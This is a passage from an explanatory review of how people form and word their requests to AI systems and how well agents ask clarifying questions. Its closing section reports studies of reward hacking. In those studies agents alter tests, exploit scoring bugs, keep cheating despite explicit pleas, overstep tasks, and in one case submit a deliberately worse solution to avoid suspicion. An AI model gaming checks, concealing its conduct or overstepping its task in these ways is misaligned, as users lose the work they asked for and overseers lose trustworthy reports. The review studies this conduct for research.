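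The other experiments by Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price. Each of 132 people heard it for 30 seconds, and some of them considered a hypothetical payment of either 10 or 50 cents for hearing it again. They then named the payment they would need for sounds of various lengths. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. The difference did not shrink over nine rounds, even though everyone knew what the sound was like.

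In a further experiment, 53 students bid against each other in small groups that had first considered either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids converged within each group, as they might if people were discovering their real preferences. But the average payment per sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. This is evidence against Plott, because practice brought bids together within each group without bringing the two conditions any closer. The evidence is limited, though, because the sessions lasted about 25 minutes and there is no ordinary market for annoying sounds.

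Ninety students, whose starting prices again came from their social security numbers, said how much they would need to be paid to hear the sound again, then ranked it against ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers $3.55, but the two groups ranked the sound about the same. They seem to have known how much they disliked the sound but not how much money would make up for it.

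Many requests have the same difficulty. The office manager booking Sam's leaving dinner might be sure she prefers a quiet room but have no settled view on whether it is worth another £10 a head.

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, questions whether people always know if a familiar activity is pleasant. Some students considered paying to hear their professor read poetry, and others considered being paid to listen. When they learned the reading was free, the first group was more willing to attend than the second.

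### Reasons people give and feelings they expect

People's explanations of a choice may not show that a settled want lies behind it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26% of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

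These people may still have had a weak preference and forgotten which face they liked more. But the finding is a problem for defining a want as what someone would endorse after seeing the outcome, because people can sincerely endorse something they turned down a few seconds earlier. Someone who accepts an AI's draft and explains why it is just what they had in mind could be doing the same thing.

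In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made an earlier and broader argument that people who explain their own behaviour often have no direct access to its causes and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right. If they examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the pair they had seen last, position would have affected only the order in which they looked, and "this one seemed nicer" would be an accurate report.

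Careful questioning can also help people notice what they prefer. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but interviewed some participants in detail about how they had chosen before revealing any swap. These participants noticed about 80% of the swaps, compared with about a third for those who weren't interviewed. So some people who seem to have no preference do have one they haven't attended to, and a good listener could help them find it.

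Requests also depend on predictions, because people usually ask for things they expect to be glad to have. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that people overestimate how strongly events will affect them. In a 1998 study, junior professors expected to be much less happy if they were denied tenure than if they received it, but professors who had been denied tenure reported being about as happy as those who had received it.

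Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of this error comes from how researchers word their questions. Someone asked "How will you feel if your candidate loses?" thinks about the election, but when later asked "How happy are you?", they also consider unrelated things such as breakfast and the weather. People predicted the strength of their feelings much more accurately when both questions asked about feelings towards the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the error also appears in studies without this fault, and the two sides still disagreed about its size.

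Even a real bias of this kind may do little harm when people make requests. Someone who overestimates how much they will enjoy every restaurant can still pick the one they will like best. The bias matters more when someone has to decide how much money or effort a thing is worth.

### Would any single wording have served?

Laboratory studies compare many answers under controlled conditions, but a researcher reading a conversation with an AI has only one request and whatever followed it. For such cases, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* offers a test for distinguishing an intention that never formed from one the speaker worded badly.

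In its example, a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this isn't what was needed, but can't say what was. Over two more exchanges, the task becomes a call to the client and then a short summary for a meeting. The test is whether any wording of the first request would have worked. If the manager had wanted a summary from the start, "Write me a short summary for the meeting" would have worked, and the fault would have been in the wording. In the example, no wording would have worked, because "there was not yet a message to word".

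The test therefore separates the two parts of the human-side gap, because perfect wording could remove only the loss that comes from people not saying what they had already decided they wanted.

Unformed intentions are harder to identify than to define. The taxonomy's coding manual lists signs of one, including vague instructions, missing constraints, heavy revision in later messages and an inability to say what one meant. But the Henderson case is invented, and by the paper's own account, independent coders have not yet tried the manual on real conversations. Some of the paper's supporting evidence also comes from speech. In conversation, the typical gap between turns is under a third of a second, while planning even a single word takes at least 0.6 seconds, so people often start talking before they know exactly what they will say. People typing to an AI have as long as they like to plan,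 though many presumably don't use that time.

The laboratory studies suggest that whether people can say what they want doesn't prove whether the want existed before the question. If the manager had said "A summary, obviously", the answer might have been a preference formed on the spot, as the price for a bet can be. Conversely, many people who couldn't describe the right logo for their shop would know it at once if they saw it. The Henderson manager might also have learned from the risk analysis that the account was in trouble and changed the task for that reason, which would be a good one.

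A stricter test, adapted from Lichtenstein and Slovic, would ask about the same detail in two ways. Someone could choose between two restaurants and later say how much more they would pay for one than the other. If the answers agreed, that would be better evidence of a settled want than a fluent reply to one question. The test should apply to each detail of a request separately.

### When parts of a person want different things

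A person's wants can also be unsettled because they conflict. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that proposals for aligning an AI with a person usually neglect that people are not aligned with themselves. Its toy model of a person has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns the parts' goals into action. "What the person wants" could then mean the result of that procedure, the goals of the individual parts, or the result of a better procedure that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no part could get more without another getting less.

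The leaving dinner shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the manager cares about saving money, doing right by Sam and getting home early, and that three restaurants each get a score out of 10 for each concern. The scores are invented.

| | Saving money | Doing right by Sam | Getting home early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud pizzeria | 9 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Quiet room | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| Set menu near the office | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

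The AI may know every score in the table and still not know which restaurant she wants, because the choice depends on how it combines the scores. If it adds them up, it books the quiet room. If it picks the restaurant that beats each of the others on most concerns, it books the pizzeria, which wins on money and on getting home. If it picks the restaurant with the highest minimum score, it books the set menu, whose lowest score is 5. Requiring a Pareto-optimal result doesn't narrow the choice, because all three restaurants are Pareto-optimal.

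The post illustrates the danger with two assistants. A user asks the first to help them be more productive. It follows the request but ignores most of what matters to them, and makes them stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. A user asks the second to choose a holiday for them and their partner. It simulates years of the user's reflection, concludes that they really want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke an argument. In serving what it takes to be the user's deeper wishes, it overrides the decision they actually made.

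Neither is much like the ideal reader. According to the post, a smart AI may understand that the first user doesn't "really want" this outcome, so the example is closer to an AI disregarding what someone wants than to a want that nobody could know. The dinner is a better case for the strong form, since an AI acting in complete good faith would still have to choose a rule. Asking the manager how she wants her concerns combined might help, but the post cautions that this can just move the conflict up a level, because people's preferences about their own preferences may also settle in many different ways.

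One commenter suggested avoiding the problem by having the AI do what the person said without causing damage. Someone replied that "do what I said" already means accepting the result of the person's own procedure, and that an AI told strictly to avoid damage might do nothing. This is convincing for systems that have to act on their own, but for a dinner, the AI could show the manager all three restaurants and let her combine the concerns herself. She would then be making the decision, though that wouldn't prove she had a rule beforehand.

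### Criteria that change while people judge

People's standards can also shift as they look at what an AI has produced. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues gave nine experienced developers a tool called EvalGen, which helps people write automatic checks on a language model's output and asks them to mark sample outputs as good or bad. The developers needed criteria to mark the outputs, but marking led some to add criteria after seeing a new kind of mistake and some to reinterpret the criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" and doubted that anyone could settle all the criteria in advance.

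The models of 2024 are well out of date, but the finding is about the people using them. The developers may have been working out what they wanted, as Slovic would expect, or they may have wanted the same thing throughout and learned what the model was likely to get wrong. Most people, for example, wouldn't think to tell a decorator not to paint the light switches until one had done it. In the second case, what the person wants is settled, but the request can't list everything to avoid because the list would be endless, though an ideal reader would guess most of it.

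Researchers could test whether people discover their criteria or form them while judging by having them judge the same outputs in different orders. If everyone ended up with similar criteria, they were probably discovering criteria they already had. If the first few outputs had a lasting effect, the criteria were at least partly formed during the judging. This also matters when developers train models on people's ratings, because early ratings in a session may follow a different standard from later ones.

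By 2026 this idea had spread from evaluating models to using them. For example, Jo and colleagues criticized assistants that finish the work too early.

### From bets and keyboards to ordinary requests

Psychologists often use nearly equal options in their experiments, because small influences show up there. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the two bets in each pair closely. In the six pairs they reported from their first experiment, the average payouts never differed by more than 28 cents. People lose little value when their choice between such options is unsettled. If the manager would be equally happy in either of two restaurants, it makes no difference that she would pick a different one on another day. People lose more when the options differ a great deal and they haven't yet noticed how, as with the guests who have trains to catch. Seeing the alternatives is also most likely to produce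 a clear answer in those cases.

Even an arbitrary preference usually has limits. Ariely and colleagues suppose that people have a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and that outside influences affect what they will pay only within that range. The manager might accept anything from £25 to £45 a head and would certainly refuse £200. An AI that asks "Around £40 a head?" could push her towards the top of her range, though the failed replications suggest that the push would often be small.

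Familiarity should make preferences more stable, but how much is uncertain. Fudenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that experience with a product or a type of decision has this effect, yet casino patrons reversed their preferences between bets even though they were used to betting. People ask AI systems for help with familiar tasks, such as writing another routine email, and with new ones, such as a first will or a wedding speech. They may be especially likely to ask for help with things they have never done. Their wants are probably less settled in those cases, and a mistake in a will can cost far more than a few dollars on a keyboard.

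Someone making an ordinary request to an AI can also reject a draft and try again, whereas most of the experiments recorded each answer only once. If Plott is right, each attempt should bring the person closer to a stable preference. On Slovic's view, the drafts partly shape what the person ends up wanting, so they may be satisfied with a result they would have rejected after seeing a different first draft.

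To measure the loss from unsettled wants directly, researchers could go back to people who have made real requests. They could ask each person in two different ways about the details the request left open, then have the person compare the outcomes of the two sets of answers. Where the answers differ but the person likes both outcomes equally, the difference would count as no loss. The remaining differences would give the size of the loss. The 15-point loss in the flight example was invented, and experiments with bets, sounds and photographs can't provide a real figure.

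## What requests leave out, and how much of it AI recovers

Even people who know exactly what they want never put all of it into words. Pranav M R and colleagues compare the problem to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers pursue accuracy until their map is as large as the empire, and useless. A prompt that specified every shadow and texture in a picture would be about as absurd.

People can say less when they share knowledge with the listener. The office manager could ask a colleague who organised the last leaving dinner for "somewhere like last time", and the colleague would know both the price and the need for gluten-free food. Leaving details out is also often efficient. If a listener would get a detail wrong one time in fifty, and correcting it would take ten minutes, mentioning it saves 12 seconds on average, which may be less than the time it takes to type.

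Leaving details out stops working when the listener fills the gaps differently. Pranav and colleagues quote an example from 1995 in which Arthur takes "city scene" to mean skyscrapers, cars and smog, while Beth imagines landscaped greenery and colourful people. Either of them could use the phrase without noticing that it was ambiguous. An AI that knows nothing about the person will probably guess wrong more often than a colleague would, so it helps to include more details. But people may keep writing as if to a colleague.

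Ambiguity is common even in short questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real web searches, and 575 had more than one reasonable reading, with an average of 4.3 each. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the person means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. Many of the ambiguous questions may still have served their purpose, because one reading can be much more likely than the others.

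### What three researchers left out

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people omit from their requests to deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. When a report wasn't what they needed, they rewrote the question until they were satisfied with the result. Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 questions and found that 176 of the last versions contained information missing from the first.

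In 45% of those 176 cases, the first question left out some of the scope, such as a period, a place or a population. In 37% it left out a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer, such as what to compare or how to present it. About a fifth left out more than one of these.

The sample is small (three people), and they shared only conversations in which they had reformulated a question, so the figures don't show how often a first question is good enough. They also don't show that the researchers could have supplied the missing part at the start. Someone who adds a technical term on the second attempt may have known it all along or learned it from the first report. If the agent can't ask questions, both omissions count as part of the human-side gap, but asking "Which enzyme do you mean?" would have helped only if the person already knew the term.

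To measure how these omissions affect answers, Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets. They had a language model delete the scope, make the terminology vaguer, drop the preferences, or do all three, then checked the edited questions by hand. Three agents answered the complete and edited questions, and another model scored every answer against the complete question. Making all three changes lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set.

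That is harsher than what the three researchers did, since most of their questions lacked only one kind of information. On one test set, DR Tulu averaged 0.79 for complete questions, about 0.6 when only the scope or only the terminology was missing, and 0.29 when everything was missing. Removing only the preferences made less difference, and the difference was often not statistically significant.

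The answers met the need less well, but their sources supported them about as well as before. Even with everything removed, the share of cited documents that backed up the claims went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. (The third agent doesn't cite its sources.) One question was about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a treatment after tonsil surgery. When the surgery was left out of the question, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood and its score halved, but someone who checked its citations would have had no particular reason to suspect a problem.

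Other omissions did no harm. When the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from a question about how methotrexate treats eczema, the answer still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score.

The shortened question about tranexamic acid gives no hint of tonsils. Even an ideal reader would have had to guess if it weren't allowed to ask questions, so in that case the loss is attributed to the human. If it were allowed to ask, one question about the setting would have recovered the missing words, so the loss counts as misreading. The agents seldom asked for clarification. When everything was missing, they did so in 0.2% to 18% of runs, depending on the agent and the test set. In 48% to 93% of runs they showed no sign of noticing a problem, and in the rest they stated an assumption and carried on.

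Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of four comparisons, runs in which the agent stated one lost more than runs in which it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents notice mainly the worst gaps. They also traced the words in the agents' searches and found that more of those words now came from neither the question nor any document the agent had found. The agents were apparently filling the gaps with whatever their training made likely.

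### Noticing and deciding to ask

To recover what a request leaves out, an AI has to notice that something is missing, decide to ask, choose a question and then use the answer. Su and Cardie separated the first two steps by giving ten models the same questions under different instructions. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when told simply to answer, they nearly always did. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in no more than about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

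The models in that study are old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 among the newest. The 60–80% also overstates how well they detect ambiguity, because most were worse at recognising clear questions as clear, and a model that called every question ambiguous would have scored 100%. Still, they didn't act on the ambiguity they detected. They asked for clarification even less when Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, although such passages can't show which Annie someone means.

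Models are also better at noticing that information is missing than at judging how much is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models logic puzzles with a known number of facts missing. The models judged fewer than 1% of the puzzles to be complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. In longer exchanges, they often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine the answer.

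*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well coding agents decide when to ask questions. GPT-4o shortened 500 real reports of software problems, mostly by removing code and error messages. Each agent received the full or the short version at random, with instructions that varied in how strongly they encouraged questions. A good agent would ask questions only about the short reports.

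| Agent | Instruction | Didn't ask about a short report | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | You can ask if anything is unclear | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Check that you have all you need | 9% | 95% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 100% | 0% |

Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not it needed to. Qwen never asked, although it was about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4, so programming skill alone doesn't make a model ask. Every question the agents failed to ask counts as misreading, because a simulated user had the full report and would have answered.

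More recent tests find the same reluctance to ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports few requests for clarification when the limits on a task are unclear, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites research in which agents made up details a software tool required instead of asking for them. But training can change this. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases across both vague and clear instructions. Su and Cardie attribute the reluctance to training that rewards answers people find helpful and gives models little reason to reveal their doubts.

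### Choosing questions that people can answer

An agent that decides to ask a question can still ask about something that matters little. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters*, where missing information cut a coding agent's success rate on 700 tasks from 43.8% to 23.7%. People don't necessarily leave out what matters most. Details of the computer's set-up were missing from only 3% of badly specified reports but ranked third in importance by Shapley value, although the margins of error overlap. Of error details and descriptions of the expected behaviour, people omit one in 65% of reports and the other in 33%, but the paper's table and text differ on which is which.

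The person also has to know the answer to the AI's question. Most people who report a crash can copy the error message, but few know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the short one didn't. By that standard, only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. Real users will sometimes know more than the full report contains, and sometimes less.

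They then trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, only to ask questions. The training rewarded questions that were specific to the problem, answerable by the user, about important kinds of information, and not already answered in the report. A separate agent did the programming on 250 tasks.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
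| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The small trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The small model therefore reached 88% of the ceiling with 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. The 88% overstates the recovery, because the agent could solve 22.4% of the tasks without any answers. Omissions had lowered the agent's success rate by 19.2 percentage points. GPT-5's questions recovered 13.2 of those points, or 69%, and the small model's recovered 14.4, or 75%. The two models' results differ by only three tasks out of 250, so the small model's main advantage was that users had fewer questions to answer.

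The remaining 4.8 points come from misreading, because the simulated user had all the missing information and an ideal reader could have obtained it by asking enough questions. The human-side gap is therefore zero by design. If the ideal reader isn't allowed to ask questions, the human-side gap could be as large as 19.2 points for an agent with the same programming skill. It would be smaller if a better reader could work out some of the missing details from the code.

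Bad questions waste the user's time and also hinder the agent. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the small model's help raised the success rate only to 24.4%, barely higher than when no questions were asked. They think the useless exchanges cluttered the information the agent had to work with. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) keeps only questions whose answers would change the code, which is close to choosing them by their value of information. It found more of the necessary questions than the coding tool Claude Code did with the same underlying model.

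Agents can also spare the user some questions by checking the available context first. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. The restaurant agent could likewise check the old receipts before asking about the price.

### Learning to ask by hiding things

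Pranav and colleagues trained an assistant for image requests by hiding information from it. They split very detailed written descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a model turn the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant then questioned a simulated user, who had the full description but was told to answer only what was asked. Finally, the assistant wrote a description for an image generator and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it included. Researchers can measure recovery exactly this way because they know what they hid.

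When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it couldn't ask any, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so training had improved its questions but not its ability to guess.

The 14% also roughly indicates how little the requests revealed. If questions aren't allowed, most of the other 86% is missing because people left it out, though an assistant that guessed better would recover some of it. If questions are allowed, everything the assistant fails to recover is misreading, and training cut that from 72% of the details to 22%. When the trained assistant could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered less, like the models that stopped early on the logic puzzles.

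Some of the simulated users stopped answering after a random number of questions, but real people stop for their own reasons, so Pranav and colleagues also ran 456 rounds with 76 people. In each round, a person saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions a round, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner, though their answers were longer. Answering questions brought the final image closer to the photograph than the first prompt had. The improvement was about twice as large with the trained assistant but small in both cases (0.016 and 0.0085 on a computed measure of similarity), and the measure doesn't show whether people liked the result more.

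The people in this study wrote fairly long prompts, typically 74 words, and could look at the photograph the whole time, but they still left out enough for good questions to help. This is a very clear case of the weak form of the claim, because the target was fixed and visible and only the wording fell short. The study also shows that an assistant can recover some of what a prompt leaves out without the person learning to write better prompts.

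The study records when people stopped answering but not why, so its data don't show which missing details they would gladly have supplied and which they didn't think were worth another answer. The first kind counts as misreading by the AI, and the second as part of the human side of the gap.

### Using the answers

An AI can ask the right question and still make poor use of the reply. In one part of *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues forced the agents to ask about the short reports. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Like the 88% above, these figures include tasks that the agents would have solved without asking.

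These differences can have more than one cause. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount from their questions, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 26.8%. Most of that difference looks like capability failure, because Haiku is weaker at programming even with full reports, and it regained a similar share of its own best performance. Qwen 3 Coder seems to have had trouble using the answers it got. When users told it which files needed changing, it searched for them again, and it solved slightly fewer of those tasks than of the others (52% against 55%), though those tasks may have been harder.

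Huang and colleagues isolated this step more cleanly. They gave several models the questions and answers from finished games of twenty questions, in which one player tries to identify a hidden thing by asking yes-or-no questions. Some models identified the thing much more reliably than others. They all had the same evidence, so those that failed were misreading it.

The order of questions can matter as well. Huang and colleagues also tested models on medical problems in which one finding determines what to check next. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers even when they eventually collected every fact they needed.

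Newer models are much better at finding out what people want, but they still miss things. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client. One copy of the agent then wrote the software, while another answered test questions about what the client required. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on the questions and completing 67% of the tasks.

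The difference between these two figures doesn't measure capability failure, because the first is an average over single requirements, while a task counts as complete only if the software passes every test. The tasks have about five questions each, so an agent that understood each requirement 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, would understand all five in only about half of the tasks. Misreading could therefore have caused many of the 33 failures. The agents also had instructions to ask about critical details, so the study doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

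### When there is nothing to recover yet

An AI's questions can recover what a user wants only if the user has already formed that preference. Simulated users always know what they want, because researchers give them a full bug report, a full description of a photograph or a complete list of requirements. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that AI features that look similar often serve different purposes. Some help people communicate a decision they have already made, some help them fill in details that are still open, and some help them discover preferences they haven't formed. The experiments with hidden information measure only how well AI helps people communicate decisions they have already made.

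Real clients may be less ready with their answers. Li and colleagues searched the original Upwork conversations for requirements missing from the first request. On average, 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came up later, and some clients may have thought of them only after seeing part of the work.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely sounded unsure, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Recovery rates from simulations are therefore probably too high. But the real people were playing customers whose goals the researchers had written, just as the people recreating photographs had a picture to copy. Replacing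 simulated users with real ones doesn't capture people's uncertainty about what they want if researchers still give them their goals.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate people who don't yet know what they want in *DiscoverLLM*. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" but can't say what tone. The person realises they want something restrained but still revealing only after seeing a very emotional draft that feels like too much and a cooler one that feels too distant. Each simulated user has a set of wishes, ranging from broad to specific, but can mention only the ones it has discovered so far. It discovers more when the AI suggests or shows something close to what it wants.

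Open questions worked poorly with these users. Kim and colleagues instructed two ordinary models to help users find out what they wanted. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. An assistant that had learned to ask excellent questions about photographs might also do poorly here, because the users couldn't answer them.

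Even these simulated users want something, though it is hidden from both them and the AI. Kim and colleagues derived each set of wishes from a finished story, article or drawing, and they acknowledge that their simulation models people discovering what they want, not constructing it. If Slovic is right about preferences, real people would often have no fixed list of wishes to score the AI against.

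Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. They picked a topic from a list but had no target to copy, which makes them the closest of the participants to ordinary users. Of those who used the model trained to help people discover what they want, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. With about 25 people per model, that is a difference of one person. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference, so people's wishes mostly just became more specific. But each person worked with only one model, so nobody saw where different drafts would have led.

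## When AI understands a request and acts against it

Clear requests and good questions help only if the AI then acts on what it has learned. In the flight example, the traveller lost 8 points because the AI misread her and another 12 because it didn't act on its own reading. Her own side of the gap was 30 points, one and a half times the AI's total of 20. Counting only the misreading would make her side look nearly four times as large as the AI's.

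Those 12 points came from a capability failure, in which the agent let the airline's form add a suitcase and insurance. The traveller would have lost just as much if the agent had known she didn't want them but accepted them anyway, as the quickest way to reach a confirmation page and report the job done. Practice with airline forms would fix the capability failure, but it might not stop an agent from knowingly accepting extras the traveller doesn't want.

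### The 2023 dispute over understanding and caring

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had removed much of what people used to call the value specification problem, which is the difficulty of writing down the outcomes people value, in a form a machine can use, without leaving out anything important. A 2019 post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov gave the example of a household robot that breaks things while cleaning because its instructions mention only the cleaning. People have so many preferences about what should stay the same, and are so used to having them met, that they forget to list them.

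Barnett's strongest argument is that GPT-4, then the leading model, already gave sensible answers about which outcomes people would approve of. Developers no longer had to list those outcomes themselves, because a few lines of code could put the question to the model. Barnett said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, had treated specifying human values as a major difficulty, for example in a 2016 talk by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He criticized MIRI for not becoming more optimistic when that got easier, but he didn't accuse it of expecting a superintelligent AI to misunderstand people.

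Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something equally complex into the AI's preferences, and "getting it into the AI's predictive model is not sufficient". He compared improving an AI's understanding to fitting smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which improves the bearings but doesn't remove the obstacle to building the machine.

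Other people developed both positions. One of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a very short instruction but doesn't solve anything. Someone answered that a stranger lacks context and can't keep up, whereas developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decisions. Another argument for Yudkowsky's position is that the better an AI's picture of the world, the easier it is to specify any goal in terms of that picture, including bad ones, so better understanding doesn't by itself make training more likely to produce the right goal.

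The older texts partly support both Barnett's claim that researchers had treated specification as the central problem and Yudkowsky's reply that the worry had always been something else. Shah recalled that when he joined the field in 2017, he thought the task was to construct a function for an AI to maximise, and that leaving out part of what people value was a key danger. He now considers that view clearly wrong. Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment depends on the AI's motive, recalled writing repeatedly between 2014 and 2020 that AI would be good at predicting what people rate highly long before it was catastrophically dangerous. He worried more about AI whose actions people couldn't understand, and about AI that behaved well only until it had a chance to misbehave.

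Neither position implies that an AI that understands people well will behave well. If Barnett is right, AI misreads people less than it did, but how often it disregards their wishes still has to be measured. One participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Someone replied that such models are not much like brains. That doesn't show what the models do when they have a reason to ignore someone's wishes, which researchers have since tested.

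### Asking the model, and stating the want outright

Much of the evidence comes from *reward hacking*, getting a high score on a task without doing it as its designer intended. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. The agent may have misread the user, thinking that only passing the tests mattered to them, or it may have understood what the user wanted and disregarded it.

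One way to tell whether a model misunderstood a request is to ask it what the person wanted. The evaluation organisation METR did this after models exploited bugs in its scoring code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that the models showed they knew their behaviour wasn't what users intended, and that they disavowed cheating. METR had tested its task instructions on people and AI agents beforehand to check that the instructions were clear.

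A model's answer after a task doesn't prove what it had inferred during the task, since it may work out what the person wanted only when asked. Asking a separate copy before the task shows only that the model could have worked it out. Reasoning written during the task is better evidence. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an agent wrote that its exploit was outside the intended scope.

An agent has little reason to hide something it expects the user to welcome, so concealment is also evidence that it knew the user would object. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained a task's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists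 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and deception. Because these are collected cases, they show that agents sometimes disregard what users want, but not how often.

The other test is to tell the model outright what the user wants and see whether it still cheats. If it cheats only because it has misunderstood, a plain instruction should stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, reprints METR's 2025 results for different wordings of a request.

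| What the request added | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| An instruction to stick to approaches the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A plea not to cheat | 80% |
| A plea not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that Stanford researchers would use the result in work on Alzheimer's, and a plea to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs for each wording. If so, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs. But misunderstanding can't easily explain why a model would cheat in 80% of runs after reading "Please do not cheat".

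The test is less informative when the behaviour stops, because a reminder can make a model follow a rule it had already understood, just as a driver who knows the speed limit may slow down at a sign. Behaviour that continues after a reminder is therefore better evidence that the model disregarded the rule than a drop in the behaviour is evidence that the model had misread it.

An agent might also persist because it has lost track of the rule during a long task or can't do the work honestly. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems, addresses the second possibility. One expected value in each problem's visible tests is wrong, so every correct program fails a test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used these problems in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. The instructions always forbade changing or bypassing the tests. They also told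 agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified, so an agent that was merely stuck could stop without breaking the rule.

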